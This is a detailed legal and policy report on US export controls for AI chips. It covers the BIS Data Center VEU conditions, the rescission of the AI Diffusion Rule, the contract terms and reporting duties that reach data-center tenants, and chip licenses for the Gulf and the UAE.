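The operator could now buy most Chinese power supplies and cables. For chips and networking equipment, BIS also changed the test from where a product was made to who made it. A router assembled in China by an American company was acceptable under this test, but one assembled in Vietnam by a Chinese company was not.

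An American cloud company that already served federal agencies would have found much of this familiar. An operator in the Gulf or Southeast Asia would often have had to build its security program from scratch and pay for outside audits every year. It might also have had to reconsider who could own it. BIS said that an operator that failed to comply could lose its status in one country or worldwide.

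### Eighteen months without enforcement

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster describes protests at the time from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS was still taking public comments on the rule that month.

An announcement of this kind does not amend the Code of Federal Regulations, and the text stayed in the Code for eighteen months. In May 2026, part 748 still contained the instructions for countries with allocations and a procedure for developers who wanted BIS to confirm that a model was below the threshold for the new weight controls. An online copy of the regulations still had the full text of supplement 10 in late August.

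Under non-enforcement, BIS would not penalize exporters for shipping without a newly required license. The effect on Data Center VEU was less clear because VEU is a permission, and the agencies needed a standard for granting it. In 2026 the written standard was supplement 10, which came from the rule BIS had said it would not enforce. Without supplement 10, the agencies would have gone back to the broad discretion they had in October 2024. An applicant therefore could not tell from the Code whether it needed a FedRAMP assessor or only a persuasive security plan.

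There was also confusion about ordinary licenses. Morrison Foerster points to a lack of clarity over parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that had restated earlier BIS positions. The headquarters test was especially vulnerable to this confusion because the rule had added a worldwide license requirement, which also covered a sale to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, an exporter might have argued that the sale no longer needed a license.

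BIS rejected that reading in its guidance of May 31, 2026, about a year after the non-enforcement announcement. In the meantime, an exporter that took the announcement at face value could have shipped chips to a buyer for which BIS still required a license.

### What the November 2026 rule removed

BIS said in the summary of the remote-access rule that it was rescinding "the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule." The rule amended Part 748 of the EAR, among other parts.

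That still leaves the fate of Data Center VEU open. BIS created the status in October 2024, three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, so undoing the later rule would not by itself abolish it. There are at least three possibilities:

- BIS removed every provision for data centers from § 748.15, leaving only the older General VEU program.
- BIS removed UVEU, NVEU and supplement 10, and restored the single Data Center VEU of October 2024.
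- BIS left some of the January 2025 text in place.

Gayed reports that BIS removed the "framework" from § 748.15, which supports the first possibility. In the same article, he writes that BIS erased the program's "cap structure," which would also fit the second. The difference hardly matters to the investors he is writing for, but an operator could apply in only one of the two cases.

The rescission was also incomplete. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS removed "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule and kept a license exception for advanced chip manufacturing. According to the two documents' official headings, BIS amended part 750 of the EAR, which covers the processing of license applications, in January 2025 but not in November 2026. So although BIS described the rule as rescinded, it may not have reversed every change to part 748.

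Even if BIS left Supplement 10 in the Code, it could hardly work in its January 2025 form. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed ECCN 4E091, which the rules for model weights depend on. Gayed reports that BIS also deleted the list of allied countries. Without that list, the 25% and 7% limits have nothing to refer to, and no one can determine which companies qualify as UVEUs.

BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the November 2024 text of § 748.15, describes a single Data Center VEU status for use in specific data centers. If BIS restored the October 2024 version, the program may now be open to more places, because the November 2026 rule introduced a license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A site in Singapore, for example, would no longer be ineligible because of its location.

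Whether an operator can apply today depends on how Federal Register document 2026-23529 amends part 748, particularly § 748.15 and supplements 7 to 10. None of these accounts settles that question. An operator planning a purchase would need to check the amended text or ask BIS before spending money on an application. Meanwhile, it could have its supplier apply for an ordinary license, which does not depend on validated end-user status.

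## Which of the operator's duties reach its tenants, and how?

Tenants sign nothing with BIS, but the operator can keep some of its promises only if tenants cooperate, because those promises concern tenants' work on rented machines. The table sorts the main conditions in BIS's October 2024 and January 2025 texts by what they require of a tenant.

| Type | Condition on the operator | Text | Effect on a tenant |
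|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | Guards, alarms, no windows in core server areas | 2025 | None directly |
| Operator only | Limits on Chinese equipment | 2024, 2025 | None directly |
| Operator only | Inventory of chips | 2024, 2025 | None directly |
| Operator only | Proof that chips have not left the country | 2025, NVEUs only | None directly |
| Information | List of current and potential customers | 2024; NVEUs only from 2025 | The operator names it to BIS |
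| Information | Half-yearly list of customers and their use | 2024 | It has to describe its work |
| Information | Logs of usage | 2024, 2025 | The operator records its activity |
| Information | Control of tenants' identities and access | 2024, 2025 | It has to account for each login |
| Information | Continuing checks on end users | 2025 | It answers questions more than once |
| Limits | No access for people working for Entity List parties | 2024, as an example | It has to check its own staff |
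| Limits | Computing thresholds for entities and countries of concern | 2024, as an example | It may face a cap |
| Limits | No activities described in part 744 | 2024, 2025 | It cannot do weapons work and certain military work |
| Limits | No support for repression or human rights abuses | 2025 | Some products become risky |
| Limits | No training of the most advanced closed models for many foreign customers | 2025 | It may need BIS's permission |

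Although BIS never enforced the 2025 conditions, both texts show what it may ask for when it attaches terms to a license.

One of the operator-only conditions concerns the location of chips, though it could be mistaken for surveillance of tenants. In January 2025, BIS asked NVEU applicants how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, and suggested using ping times, the time a signal takes to reach a nearby secure server and return. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 kilometers from the server. The test does not show where the tenant's staff are.

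### What the operator tells BIS about its tenants

In the October 2024 rule, BIS did not define a "potential" customer. The term could cover a company that had signed a letter of intent for a thousand chips, or one that had only asked for a price. An operator might therefore have given the US government a startup's name before the startup had decided to rent anything.

In January 2025, BIS dropped the question for UVEUs, the companies from closely allied countries, but kept it for NVEUs. It gave no reason in supplement 8. The largest American cloud companies have so many customers that a full list would have been little use to a reviewer, which may be part of the reason.

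The duty to report material changes also applied to this list. An operator with three large tenants probably had to tell BIS promptly if a new company replaced one of them. Adding one small customer to a thousand others would hardly be a material change, so the operator probably did not have to report it.

Under the rule in the Federal Register, an approved operator had to file a half-yearly report that listed its current customers "with a description of their utilization" and separately described how the site's computing power was being used. BIS set no minimum size for a customer, so on its face the requirement covered even a startup renting eight chips. BIS kept some discretion, since operators were to provide this information "as appropriate" and each authorization would specify what the reports had to contain.

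It is unclear whether operators had to report customers whose rentals ended before the report was due. For example, a startup that used a site from February to April would no longer have been a current customer when the report was due in July. But the report covered January through June, so a careful operator would probably have included the startup.

BIS also gave no example of an adequate description. "Model training, 200 chips" might have been enough, or BIS might have wanted to know what the model was for. A company that rents out raw machines can see who holds an account, how many chips it uses and how much data goes in and out. Without looking inside the tenant's systems, the company usually cannot tell whether the chips are training a model to read X-rays or one to pick targets. It has to ask the tenant, which means much of what BIS received would have been tenants' descriptions of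 their own work.

### Logs and logins

The operator could compare those accounts with its logs. In October 2024, BIS asked only for a logging and monitoring plan. In supplement 10, BIS required the operator to "establish accountability for usage" and keep records of it, including the use of fine-tuning tools and other companies' APIs. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of data.

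BIS did not specify whether the operator had to record the content of a tenant's work or only its timing and volume. The difference matters to a startup whose prompts contain patients' records or its own source code. BIS did require the operator to keep its records for five years and produce them on request, so information about a tenant could remain on file for years after the tenancy ended.

Identity and access management is the procedure for creating accounts, deciding what each account can reach and closing it when someone leaves. BIS asked cloud providers to describe how they did this for tenants. The request made sense alongside the bans on particular people, because an operator cannot tell whether one of the engineers sharing a password also works for a barred company. A tenant would probably have had to give up shared logins and tell the operator promptly about staff changes.

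Supplement 10 may have gone further and covered tenants' staff, because BIS required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center "or corresponding systems." A tenant's engineer who logs in from another country arguably has access to such a system. The requirement appears under personnel security, and most of the surrounding text concerns the operator's own staff, so the more natural reading leaves out tenants' engineers. Still, an operator worried about its status could have asked a tenant for the names and employment histories of its technical team.

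In supplement 10, BIS also required the operator to continue its "end user due diligence" after a tenant signed up. A startup that took money from a new investor or changed its product could therefore expect a second questionnaire.

### Whom the operator has to keep out

One of the access bans that BIS gave as an example in October 2024 covered "any national" working for or on behalf of a party on the Entity List, so the person's nationality makes no difference. A Canadian consultant who advises a listed Chinese laboratory part-time would be barred from logging in, even when working for a startup in Abu Dhabi. The ban would not apply to a Chinese engineer who doesn't work for or on behalf of a listed party.

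This condition can be hard for a small company to meet. A startup may use freelancers, part-time academics and advisers with several employers, and may never have asked them who else pays them. The operator sees only the account, so it cannot find this out on its own.

Another example was a ban on people working for "entities and/or countries of concern." BIS defined neither term in the rule. Someone who works for a country is presumably a government employee, but an entity of concern could be any company that BIS chose to name in the letter. A tenant might not know that BIS had named its client or shareholder, because BIS does not publish the letters in full.

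BIS also suggested that an operator might promise not to supply computing power above "prohibited thresholds" to entities or countries of concern, but it gave no figure for those thresholds. The wording implies that such a customer could rent a small amount of computing power. That is hard to reconcile with a total ban on its staff, so BIS may have intended the two conditions for different cases.

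Suppose a letter set the threshold at 1 million TPP per customer. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, a customer could rent 63 chips. If the customer set up two subsidiaries and each rented 63, the operator would notice that the total exceeded the limit only if it knew the subsidiaries had the same parent. An operator therefore needs ownership information even to apply a limit on quantity.

BIS disregards a company's own address when it applies its headquarters test to chip buyers, so an operator has to ask about a tenant's ultimate parent to find out whether the tenant counts as Chinese under the test.

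### What tenants may not do

The October 2024 ban on part 744 activities covered a tenant's work as well as the operator's, because a tenant running a job is using the chips. Part 744 covers weapons of mass destruction, certain military uses, military-intelligence uses, and dealings with Entity List parties.

BIS worded the restriction without mentioning what the operator knew. Many of the controls in part 744 apply only if someone knows of the forbidden use, so an operator deceived by a tenant could argue that it had not broken the condition, but the text does not settle the point. It was safer for an operator to ask every tenant about its intended use and reserve the right to stop the work.

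BIS requires customer checks with a similar aim for some chip exports to China. Its January 2026 terms in the Federal Register give parties prohibited under part 744 as an example of the remote users these checks are meant to keep out.

Supplement 10 also made the operator "responsible for ensuring" that no one used the equipment to support military or intelligence bodies headquartered or located in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS could add similar bodies from other countries by informing the operator. The operator was likewise responsible for ensuring that no one used the equipment for activities that enable human rights abuses or the repression of democracy, such as censorship, arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and abusive genetic collection.

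BIS did not define these activities in supplement 10. A startup that removed illegal posts for a social network could have looked like a censor to a nervous compliance officer, particularly if a government supplied the list of posts. Companies that matched faces for airports or analyzed DNA for hospitals would have had similar trouble. An operator had little to gain from taking that risk for a small customer.

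Tenants with defense customers faced a further difficulty because BIS required the operator and its staff to have no ties to "military end users," including research agreements and joint activities. An ordinary rental was probably neither a research agreement nor a joint activity, but a discounted rental in return for shared research might have been both.

### The limits on training in January 2025

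Supplement 10 also restricted the training of the closed models covered by ECCN 4E091, for which BIS set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Without BIS's permission, an operator could not train such a model outside the allied countries. Nor could it provide infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw computing capacity, to train one anywhere for a customer headquartered outside those countries without that permission.

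An Indian company renting machines in Ireland would have needed permission because of its headquarters. An American company renting in Abu Dhabi would probably have needed it because of the location, although BIS worded the location rule as a limit on training by the operator and did not explicitly mention a tenant's own training run. BIS covered training "in whole or in part," so a customer could not get around the limit by dividing a run among several sites.

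Few startups would have come near the threshold of 10^26 operations. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, a thousand chips do 4 × 10^17 per second and would take almost eight years to reach 10^26. The restriction was aimed at a handful of companies that rent tens of thousands of chips at once.

BIS allowed fine-tuning of a covered model if it took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training. Developers often keep the original count secret, so a tenant might not have been able to calculate its exact limit. But every covered model had taken at least 10^26 operations to train, so the tenant could have safely used up to 2.5 × 10^25. The same thousand chips would need about two years to perform that many.

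BIS did not specify whether the 25% allowance applied to each round of fine-tuning separately or to all rounds combined. A company that fine-tuned a model three times, using 20% each time, would be within the limit if the rounds were counted separately, but would reach 60% if they were added together.

Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, was exempt. Operators could provide it through an API or by renting out machines, and BIS wrote that it would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. The exemption applied wherever the customer was headquartered, so supplement 10 did not itself bar an ordinary Chinese company from renting a validated operator's chips for inference. The military, intelligence and part 744 restrictions still applied, and BIS could add others.

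An operator would have had trouble telling permitted work from restricted work. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding good attempts, and generating those attempts is inference. From outside, a server doing this can look much like one answering customers, so the operator would again have depended on what the tenant told it.

These limits are now only history, since BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026.

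### How the conditions get into a tenant's contract

Operators usually pass their duties on to tenants through the rental contract, a practice lawyers call flow-down. The EAR have no standard contract for renting chips. The nearest official model is BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers what chip suppliers should ask their buyers.

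BIS suggested that suppliers ask where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered and how the buyer will use the chips. A buyer that sells IaaS should attest that it is not giving access to advanced chips for training models on behalf of parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Every buyer should also promise to comply with the EAR and "flow-down these EAR requirements to its customers."

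The flow-down promise, read strictly, may not cover tenants, because BIS linked it to later reexports and transfers of items, and a tenant that rents capacity receives no item. On that reading, the promise would apply to a company that buys the operator's old servers but not to one that rents access to its servers. Either way, the operator has to question its tenants, because it cannot otherwise honestly attest that it is not training models for Chinese companies.

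BIS described these steps as best practices and left suppliers free to keep their own procedures. But it treats unwillingness to attest as a possible red flag, its term for a sign that someone may be evading export controls. Another red flag is an IaaS company's inability to affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. This question about headquarters goes beyond the attestation, which covers only training.

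For an operator that had accepted the Data Center VEU conditions, the rental contract would have needed several terms:

- **Ownership.** The tenant warrants where it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters and promises to report changes. This supports the computing thresholds and the bans on entities of concern. A warranty is a promise that a statement is true, and the operator can claim damages if it is false.
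- **Use.** The tenant promises not to use the machines for part 744 activities or to let barred people log in. Under supplement 10, it would also have had to state whether it planned to train a covered model.
- **Disclosure.** The tenant agrees that the operator may give its name and a description of its work to the US government. Without this term, the half-yearly report could breach an ordinary confidentiality clause.
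- **Audit.** The tenant lets the operator examine records of its use. US officials can inspect the operator, but the operator may have no right to open a tenant's files for them unless the contract provides one.
- **Suspension.** The operator may cut off access on suspicion, without waiting for proof. It needs this because § 748.15 does not guarantee it any notice before BIS suspends its own status.
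- **Resale.** The tenant may not rent the capacity to anyone else without consent. Otherwise, the operator would report one customer to BIS while an unknown company used the chips.

A ban on resale has to distinguish between a startup that passes raw computing capacity to another company and one that sells a finished product running on the same chips. A translation app may have users in China, but they cannot run their own programs on the startup's servers. If an operator copies the flow-down language without this distinction, the startup could end up promising to check every subscriber's ownership.

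BIS is not a party to the contract and cannot enforce it. If a tenant breaks a promise, the operator can end the rental or sue, while BIS can act against the operator's authorization. But BIS may be able to act directly against a tenant that lies. The EAR prohibit false statements made to BIS "indirectly through any other person" in connection with export control documents, and a tenant that misidentifies its parent company to the operator for a certification to BIS may violate that provision itself.

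Contracts have become a more important way of passing duties to tenants since the BIS remote-access rule took effect. The rule requires data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer checks and contracts in response.

### Who can see the customer list

A startup may worry less about the US government than about competitors learning which chips it rents and why. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR, gives it some protection. It requires the Commerce Department to withhold from the public information obtained in connection with license applications, other authorizations and reporting requirements. The section specifically mentions requests for advisory opinions, the form a Data Center VEU application took.

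Despite the protection, the Secretary of Commerce can release the information after determining that this is in the national interest, and congressional committees can obtain it. The statute also does not restrict an applicant's customer list to BIS, so officials from the other departments on the review committee could see it.

Foreign law might restrict what the operator can disclose. The exception for "a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances" applied to the customer list in the application but not to the half-yearly report, which had only the phrase "as appropriate." An operator whose local law barred disclosure could therefore have applied without the list and then had to report the same names six months later, unless its approval letter dealt with the problem.

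A private confidentiality agreement is a weaker reason for withholding information. If it counted as a legal prohibition, operators and tenants could avoid the requirement by signing one. BIS did not address whether it counts, but an operator would have been unwise to rely on such an agreement.

Privacy law mainly protects people, and most entries on a customer list are companies. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, does not cover a company's name and legal form, but it does cover the names of engineers in an access log. Where the GDPR applies, a US reporting duty does not by itself justify sending those names, because the "legal obligation" basis covers only duties under EU or member-state law. The operator would need another basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the engineers' own, and would have to follow the rules on sending data abroad. It could avoid much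 of this difficulty by reporting companies without naming their engineers.

### What an operator is taken to know

Some restrictions on tenants come from part 744 and apply regardless of Data Center VEU or any contract. Part 744 also applies to chips that arrived under an ordinary license or didn't need one. Many of its controls depend on "knowledge."

Part 772 of the EAR defines "knowledge" to include both certainty that something is true or will happen and awareness of a high probability that it is or will. Phrases such as "reason to know" have the same meaning. BIS can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. An operator that never asks who owns its tenants, hoping to have nothing to report, is therefore in a worse position than one that asked sensible questions and got convincing but false answers.

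Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants 2,000 chips for three months. It pays from a bank account in Shenzhen, sends its support requests from there, and will not name its parent company. Together these facts make it highly probable that the parent is Chinese, though no single one proves it. BIS's guidance lists an incomplete answer about headquarters as a red flag by itself. If the operator goes ahead without resolving these points, it may have knowledge of the ownership in the legal sense, even though none of its staff are sure of it.

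In 2025, knowing about ownership did not put an operator in violation unless it also knew certain facts about the use, which BIS described in a policy statement.

### The May 2025 policy statement

On May 13, 2025, the same day as its industry guidance, BIS (2025) described three kinds of activity connected with training AI models that may need a license:

- A supplier sends advanced chips to a company such as an IaaS provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for or on behalf of parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.
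- Someone transfers chips within a country, by changing their end use or end user, knowing that the new user will train models for such parties. BIS included chips that an IaaS provider already holds.
- A US person provides support or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that it will be used for such training or may assist it.

In each case, the license requirement also depends on knowledge that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A rental to a company that builds analysis tools for Chinese military intelligence met that test, while a rental to a Chinese retailer for training a shopping assistant did not.

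BIS called the statement an update to its earlier advisory opinions, so renting out a chip may have come to count as transferring it. The item on in-country transfers can be read that way, since a new tenant might count as a new end user, or as covering only a provider that hands the chips over to another company. BIS did not explain how either reading fits with its 2009 opinion. Lawyers do not seem to have dismissed the older view. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* finds that even the November 2026 rule narrows it without entirely overturning it.

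The item about US persons can apply directly to a tenant. A startup incorporated in Delaware is a US person wherever it rents its machines. If the startup agrees to train a model for a Chinese client, knowing that the client will use the model for military intelligence, it needs a license for its own work regardless of its contract with the operator. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* names both data centers and financial institutions as companies whose support concerned BIS, so a startup's bank or investors may also ask about its clients.

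Foreign startups also risk losing access to US technology for work that was legal when they did it. BIS warned that "even where no violation of the EAR occurs," it may put a foreign party on the Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, including by training models that could support these uses.

The phrase "for or on behalf of" makes these rules difficult to avoid by using an intermediary. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets the phrase as covering both direct and indirect work. Under that interpretation, a startup in Dubai that trains a model for a Singaporean reseller should ask who the reseller's client is.

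Some summaries made the statement sound broader than it was. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* warns of consequences when a provider knows, or has reason to know, that its chips will be used to train models by or for parties from countries of concern. It doesn't mention that the license requirement depended on a military or weapons use. BIS encouraged this simplification by suggesting an attestation for IaaS providers that covers all training for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

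The shortcut was practical because an operator can check a parent company in a register but cannot easily check what a customer will do with a model next year. But the shortcut meant that an operator following BIS's suggestions might have turned away the Chinese retailer in 2025, although the law did not require this.

### Whether a tenant can object

Section 748.15 and its supplements do not give a tenant the right to learn that its name has gone to BIS, or to get an explanation if the operator refuses service because of a condition in the operator's approval letter. A rejected startup may be unable to tell whether BIS barred it, the operator misread the letter, or a salesperson used export controls as an excuse.

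The general appeals procedure in part 756 of the EAR is open to any person "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of BIS, with exceptions that include challenges to regulations. A tenant would struggle to use it, because the action that harms the tenant is usually a private company's decision to refuse or suspend service, and BIS has only imposed a condition on someone else. A tenant barred by name in a letter would have a better argument that BIS had affected it directly, but it would first have to find out what was in the letter.

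The courts offer little more, because Congress exempted BIS's work under the Export Control Reform Act from the part of US administrative law that people normally use to challenge an agency in court. Constitutional claims and claims that BIS exceeded its legal powers may still be possible. A foreign startup with no presence in the United States would have difficulty bringing a constitutional claim, since US courts generally do not extend constitutional rights to foreign companies abroad.

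A company on the Entity List is publicly named, and the EAR give it a procedure for asking BIS to remove or change its listing. Section 748.15 has no equivalent for a tenant that an approval letter excludes.

That leaves the rental contract, which a startup can try to negotiate before it signs. It could ask the operator to notify it, where the law allows, before disclosing its name, to give reasons for any suspension, to keep its data available for a fixed period after a suspension, and to refund unused capacity. A tenant reserving thousands of chips may get some of these terms, but one that opens an account online with a credit card will usually have to accept the operator's standard terms.

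## Has any data center been approved, and how else have chips gone abroad?

BIS has probably not approved any data center, either on the October 2024 terms or as a UVEU or NVEU. As of December 5, 2026, there were no known approvals or applicants. Advanced chips have gone to foreign data centers anyway, mostly under ordinary licenses. Since July 2026, some recipients in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have also been able to get them without a license, through a separate list of approved companies.

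### Where an approval would appear

When BIS launched the program, it said it would identify each authorized data center by name and location in the EAR. Any approval should therefore appear in the public list in supplement 7 to part 748, where the column for the type of authorization would distinguish a data center from the older General VEU entries. A tenant whose operator claims to hold the status can look for the site there.

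The lack of any announcement is weaker evidence than a complete history of that list would be, but other evidence also suggests that no data center has been approved. GovConExec cited an October 2024 Reuters report that the program could ease chip shipments to data centers in the Middle East, so approvals were most likely in the Gulf. But when BIS loosened its rules for the UAE in 2026, it described the country's previous treatment at length without mentioning an approved data center there. It then put the obvious candidates for approval, including Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, on a new list.

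*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* lists filing codes for UVEU and NVEU shipments. The codes show only that the government's export filing system was ready for such shipments, not that anyone used the program.

Applicants are harder to identify because BIS does not publish applications, and the confidentiality provision in the Export Control Reform Act covers them. Nobody outside the government can say how many of the ten expected applications BIS received.

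BIS has not explained the apparent lack of approvals, but the timing accounts for much of it. The original terms lasted 103 days before the AI Diffusion Rule replaced them. In that time, an operator would have had to write its security plans, get its government to negotiate assurances with Washington, and wait for a committee decision. It also had a reason to wait before applying, because BIS said at the launch that it was developing more regulations and guidance for the program. The AI Diffusion Rule's redesigned version lasted only four months before BIS announced it would stop enforcing the rule.

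BIS had promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, so for the next fourteen months an operator could still hope for a new version of the program. But on July 14, 2026, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement and was working on other rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status with AI Chip Access* (2026).

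### What happened to the chip factories in China

There is no data center to study, so the best evidence of how secure the status would be comes from General VEU, under which BIS approved factories in China. Two of the largest holders were the South Korean memory-chip makers SK hynix and Samsung. SK hynix's entry for its Wuxi plant cites Federal Register notices going back to 2010, and Samsung's entry for its Xi'an plant goes back to 2013.

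In October 2023, a year after the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment for China, BIS greatly widened both approvals. BIS's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) let the plants receive almost anything subject to the EAR that they needed to develop or produce memory chips. Samsung's approval covered NAND, which keeps data when the power is off, and SK hynix's covered DRAM, a computer's working memory. The main exception was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) equipment, which prints the finest circuit patterns. BIS also exempted the two companies from several end-use restrictions in part 744.

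BIS presented the change as both a trade measure and a favor to an ally, South Korea. It titled the announcement *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023). A company planning its next factory investment could reasonably have taken the announcement as a long-term commitment.

The wide approvals lasted a little over two years. On August 29, 2025, under a new administration, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it was ending them. BIS called the program a "Biden-era loophole," although it had created the program in 2007 and only the 2023 expansion dated from the Biden administration. It objected that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege and that this put US companies at a disadvantage.

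BIS's formal notice, published on September 2, removed Samsung, SK hynix and a former Intel plant in Dalian from the list as of December 31, 2025. The Dalian plant by then belonged to SK hynix, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. BIS did not, in either document, accuse the companies of diverting equipment or breaking a condition. They lost the status because US policy had changed, and their own compliance could not have prevented it.

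Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's plant in Nanjing lost its status on the same date, though BIS did not name it in the notice. This suggests that Federal Register notices do not list every holder of validated status, so they may be incomplete for data centers too.

BIS expected the removals to produce 1,000 additional license applications a year, or about four every working day, work that the status had saved the companies and their suppliers. BIS said it would grant licenses to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

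The companies eventually received annual licenses, which are less burdensome than a license for every shipment. On December 30, 2025, one day before their validated end-user approvals ended, Reuters reported in a story carried by Business Standard that the United States had granted Samsung and SK hynix licenses to bring chipmaking equipment into their Chinese plants during 2026. TSMC also received an annual license. Cao (2025), in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*, quotes a statement that the license let suppliers ship to Nanjing "without the need for individual vendor licenses." In daily use, the annual licenses are close to validated status, but they expire each year.

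By the fall of 2026, the annual renewals were giving the US government a say in Samsung's and SK Hynix's investment plans. *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's account of a Reuters story, reports that both companies were upgrading their Chinese factories to make more advanced memory. Samsung said it was doing so in close cooperation with Washington. The upgrades seem to conflict with BIS's 2025 statement that it would not license them. BIS may have relaxed the policy, or the upgrades may rely on equipment that needs no new license.

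Expanding SK hynix's Dalian plant has been more difficult. According to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), US officials held up licenses for American equipment the company wanted there. SK hynix argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for new factories in New York. If the Dalian plant had validated status as broad as the Wuxi plant's, suppliers could have shipped most of that equipment without applying for individual licenses.

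It is debatable how far this applies to data centers. The factories were in China, where US policy is most restrictive, and Data Center VEU excluded China from the start. A data center in a friendly country would probably have faced less political risk. But companies from South Korea, a treaty ally, still lost approvals they had held for twelve and fifteen years.

Revocation would also affect a data center differently from a chip factory. A factory needs a constant supply of parts and chemicals, so losing access to them can stop production within weeks. Servers already running can continue for years unless the government orders otherwise. The operator would mainly lose the ability to expand and to replace failed machines. A startup would be most at risk if it had signed up for capacity that the operator had not yet installed.

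### Licenses for the Gulf

The Gulf states have obtained chips through export licenses instead. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. New licenses received that September covered the equivalent of another 60,400. The A100 is an older chip with a TPP of 4,992, so the total of 81,900 comes to about 409 million TPP.

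That is a large amount by the standards of the AI Diffusion Rule. A UVEU would have needed about 5.8 billion TPP worldwide to place that much in the UAE under the 7% limit for a single country. That worldwide total equals roughly 370,000 chips of the size the White House used for its estimates. The government could approve the shipments through individual licenses without applying any such formula.

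Local companies got licenses soon afterwards. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized exports to G42 and Humain, a state-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia. Both could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The US and Saudi governments signed a memorandum on AI the same week.

The department said that both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which BIS would monitor, but it did not publish them. So a startup renting from Humain could not look up whether Humain had to report its customers, or whether the license barred certain people from logging in. Tenants would have had the same difficulty with Data Center VEU approval letters, although BIS did publish examples of the conditions those letters might include.

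### The UAE's list of approved companies

BIS went further for the UAE in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect on July 10, 2026. It moved the country out of the group of missile-technology concern and into Country Group A:5, which contains close US partners. For most countries, that move would have ended the license requirement for advanced chips under BIS's enforcement at the time. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only the recipients listed in a new supplement 8 to part 740 (not supplement 8 to part 748, which is the questionnaire for validated end-users).

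The list has three parts:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned corporations, contractors and grantees do not count as agencies.
- **G42 and Core42**, its cloud computing business. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

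The list had the same names in late August, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). BIS also wrote that it intended to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that is not on the list.

In the Federal Register rule, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by the expiry date of April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. BIS did not explain what would count as becoming a US company. They might need to move their headquarters, set up a US parent company or sell a majority stake to American investors, and these changes would have very different effects on who controls the data centers. A startup negotiating a two-year contract with Core42 in December 2026 would have reason to ask what happens to planned capacity if the approval lapses four months later.

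Other companies can ask to join the list with the same kind of advisory opinion request used for Data Center VEU, but the decision process differs. The Secretary of Commerce consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, then decides within 30 days of receiving the request, with no provision for pausing that period. The departments of Defense and Energy, either of which could block a unanimous vote on a validated end-user, have no formal role.

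BIS published few conditions, and the regulation contains nothing about a minimum level of security, a customer list, half-yearly reports or data center inspections. BIS left the address column for G42 and Core42 empty and explained that addresses only help exporters identify a company, so the approval does not depend on a particular building. An approved company can pass chips to another approved company within the UAE, whereas a Data Center VEU could move them only among its own approved sites.

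The May 2025 US-UAE agreement on AI, or its side documents, may contain stricter promises about customers and security. BIS described the arrangement as consistent with that agreement but did not set out the agreement's terms in the rule. BIS also reminded exporters that being on the list does not override the restrictions on end uses and end users in part 744.

#### Whether a tenant has to be on the list

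The license-free treatment applies only if the recipient "and all end users" of the chips have approval. This could be read as barring Microsoft from renting machines in Abu Dhabi to any company not on the list, which would leave it with very few customers.

BIS probably did not mean that, because it referred to the EAR's ordinary definition of an end user, the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. A startup that logs in to a server over the internet uses the server but does not receive it. This reading also fits BIS's 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity is not an export to the customer. But the rule does not address tenants, and a cautious operator might hesitate over a customer that reserves a whole cluster for several years and decides how to configure it.

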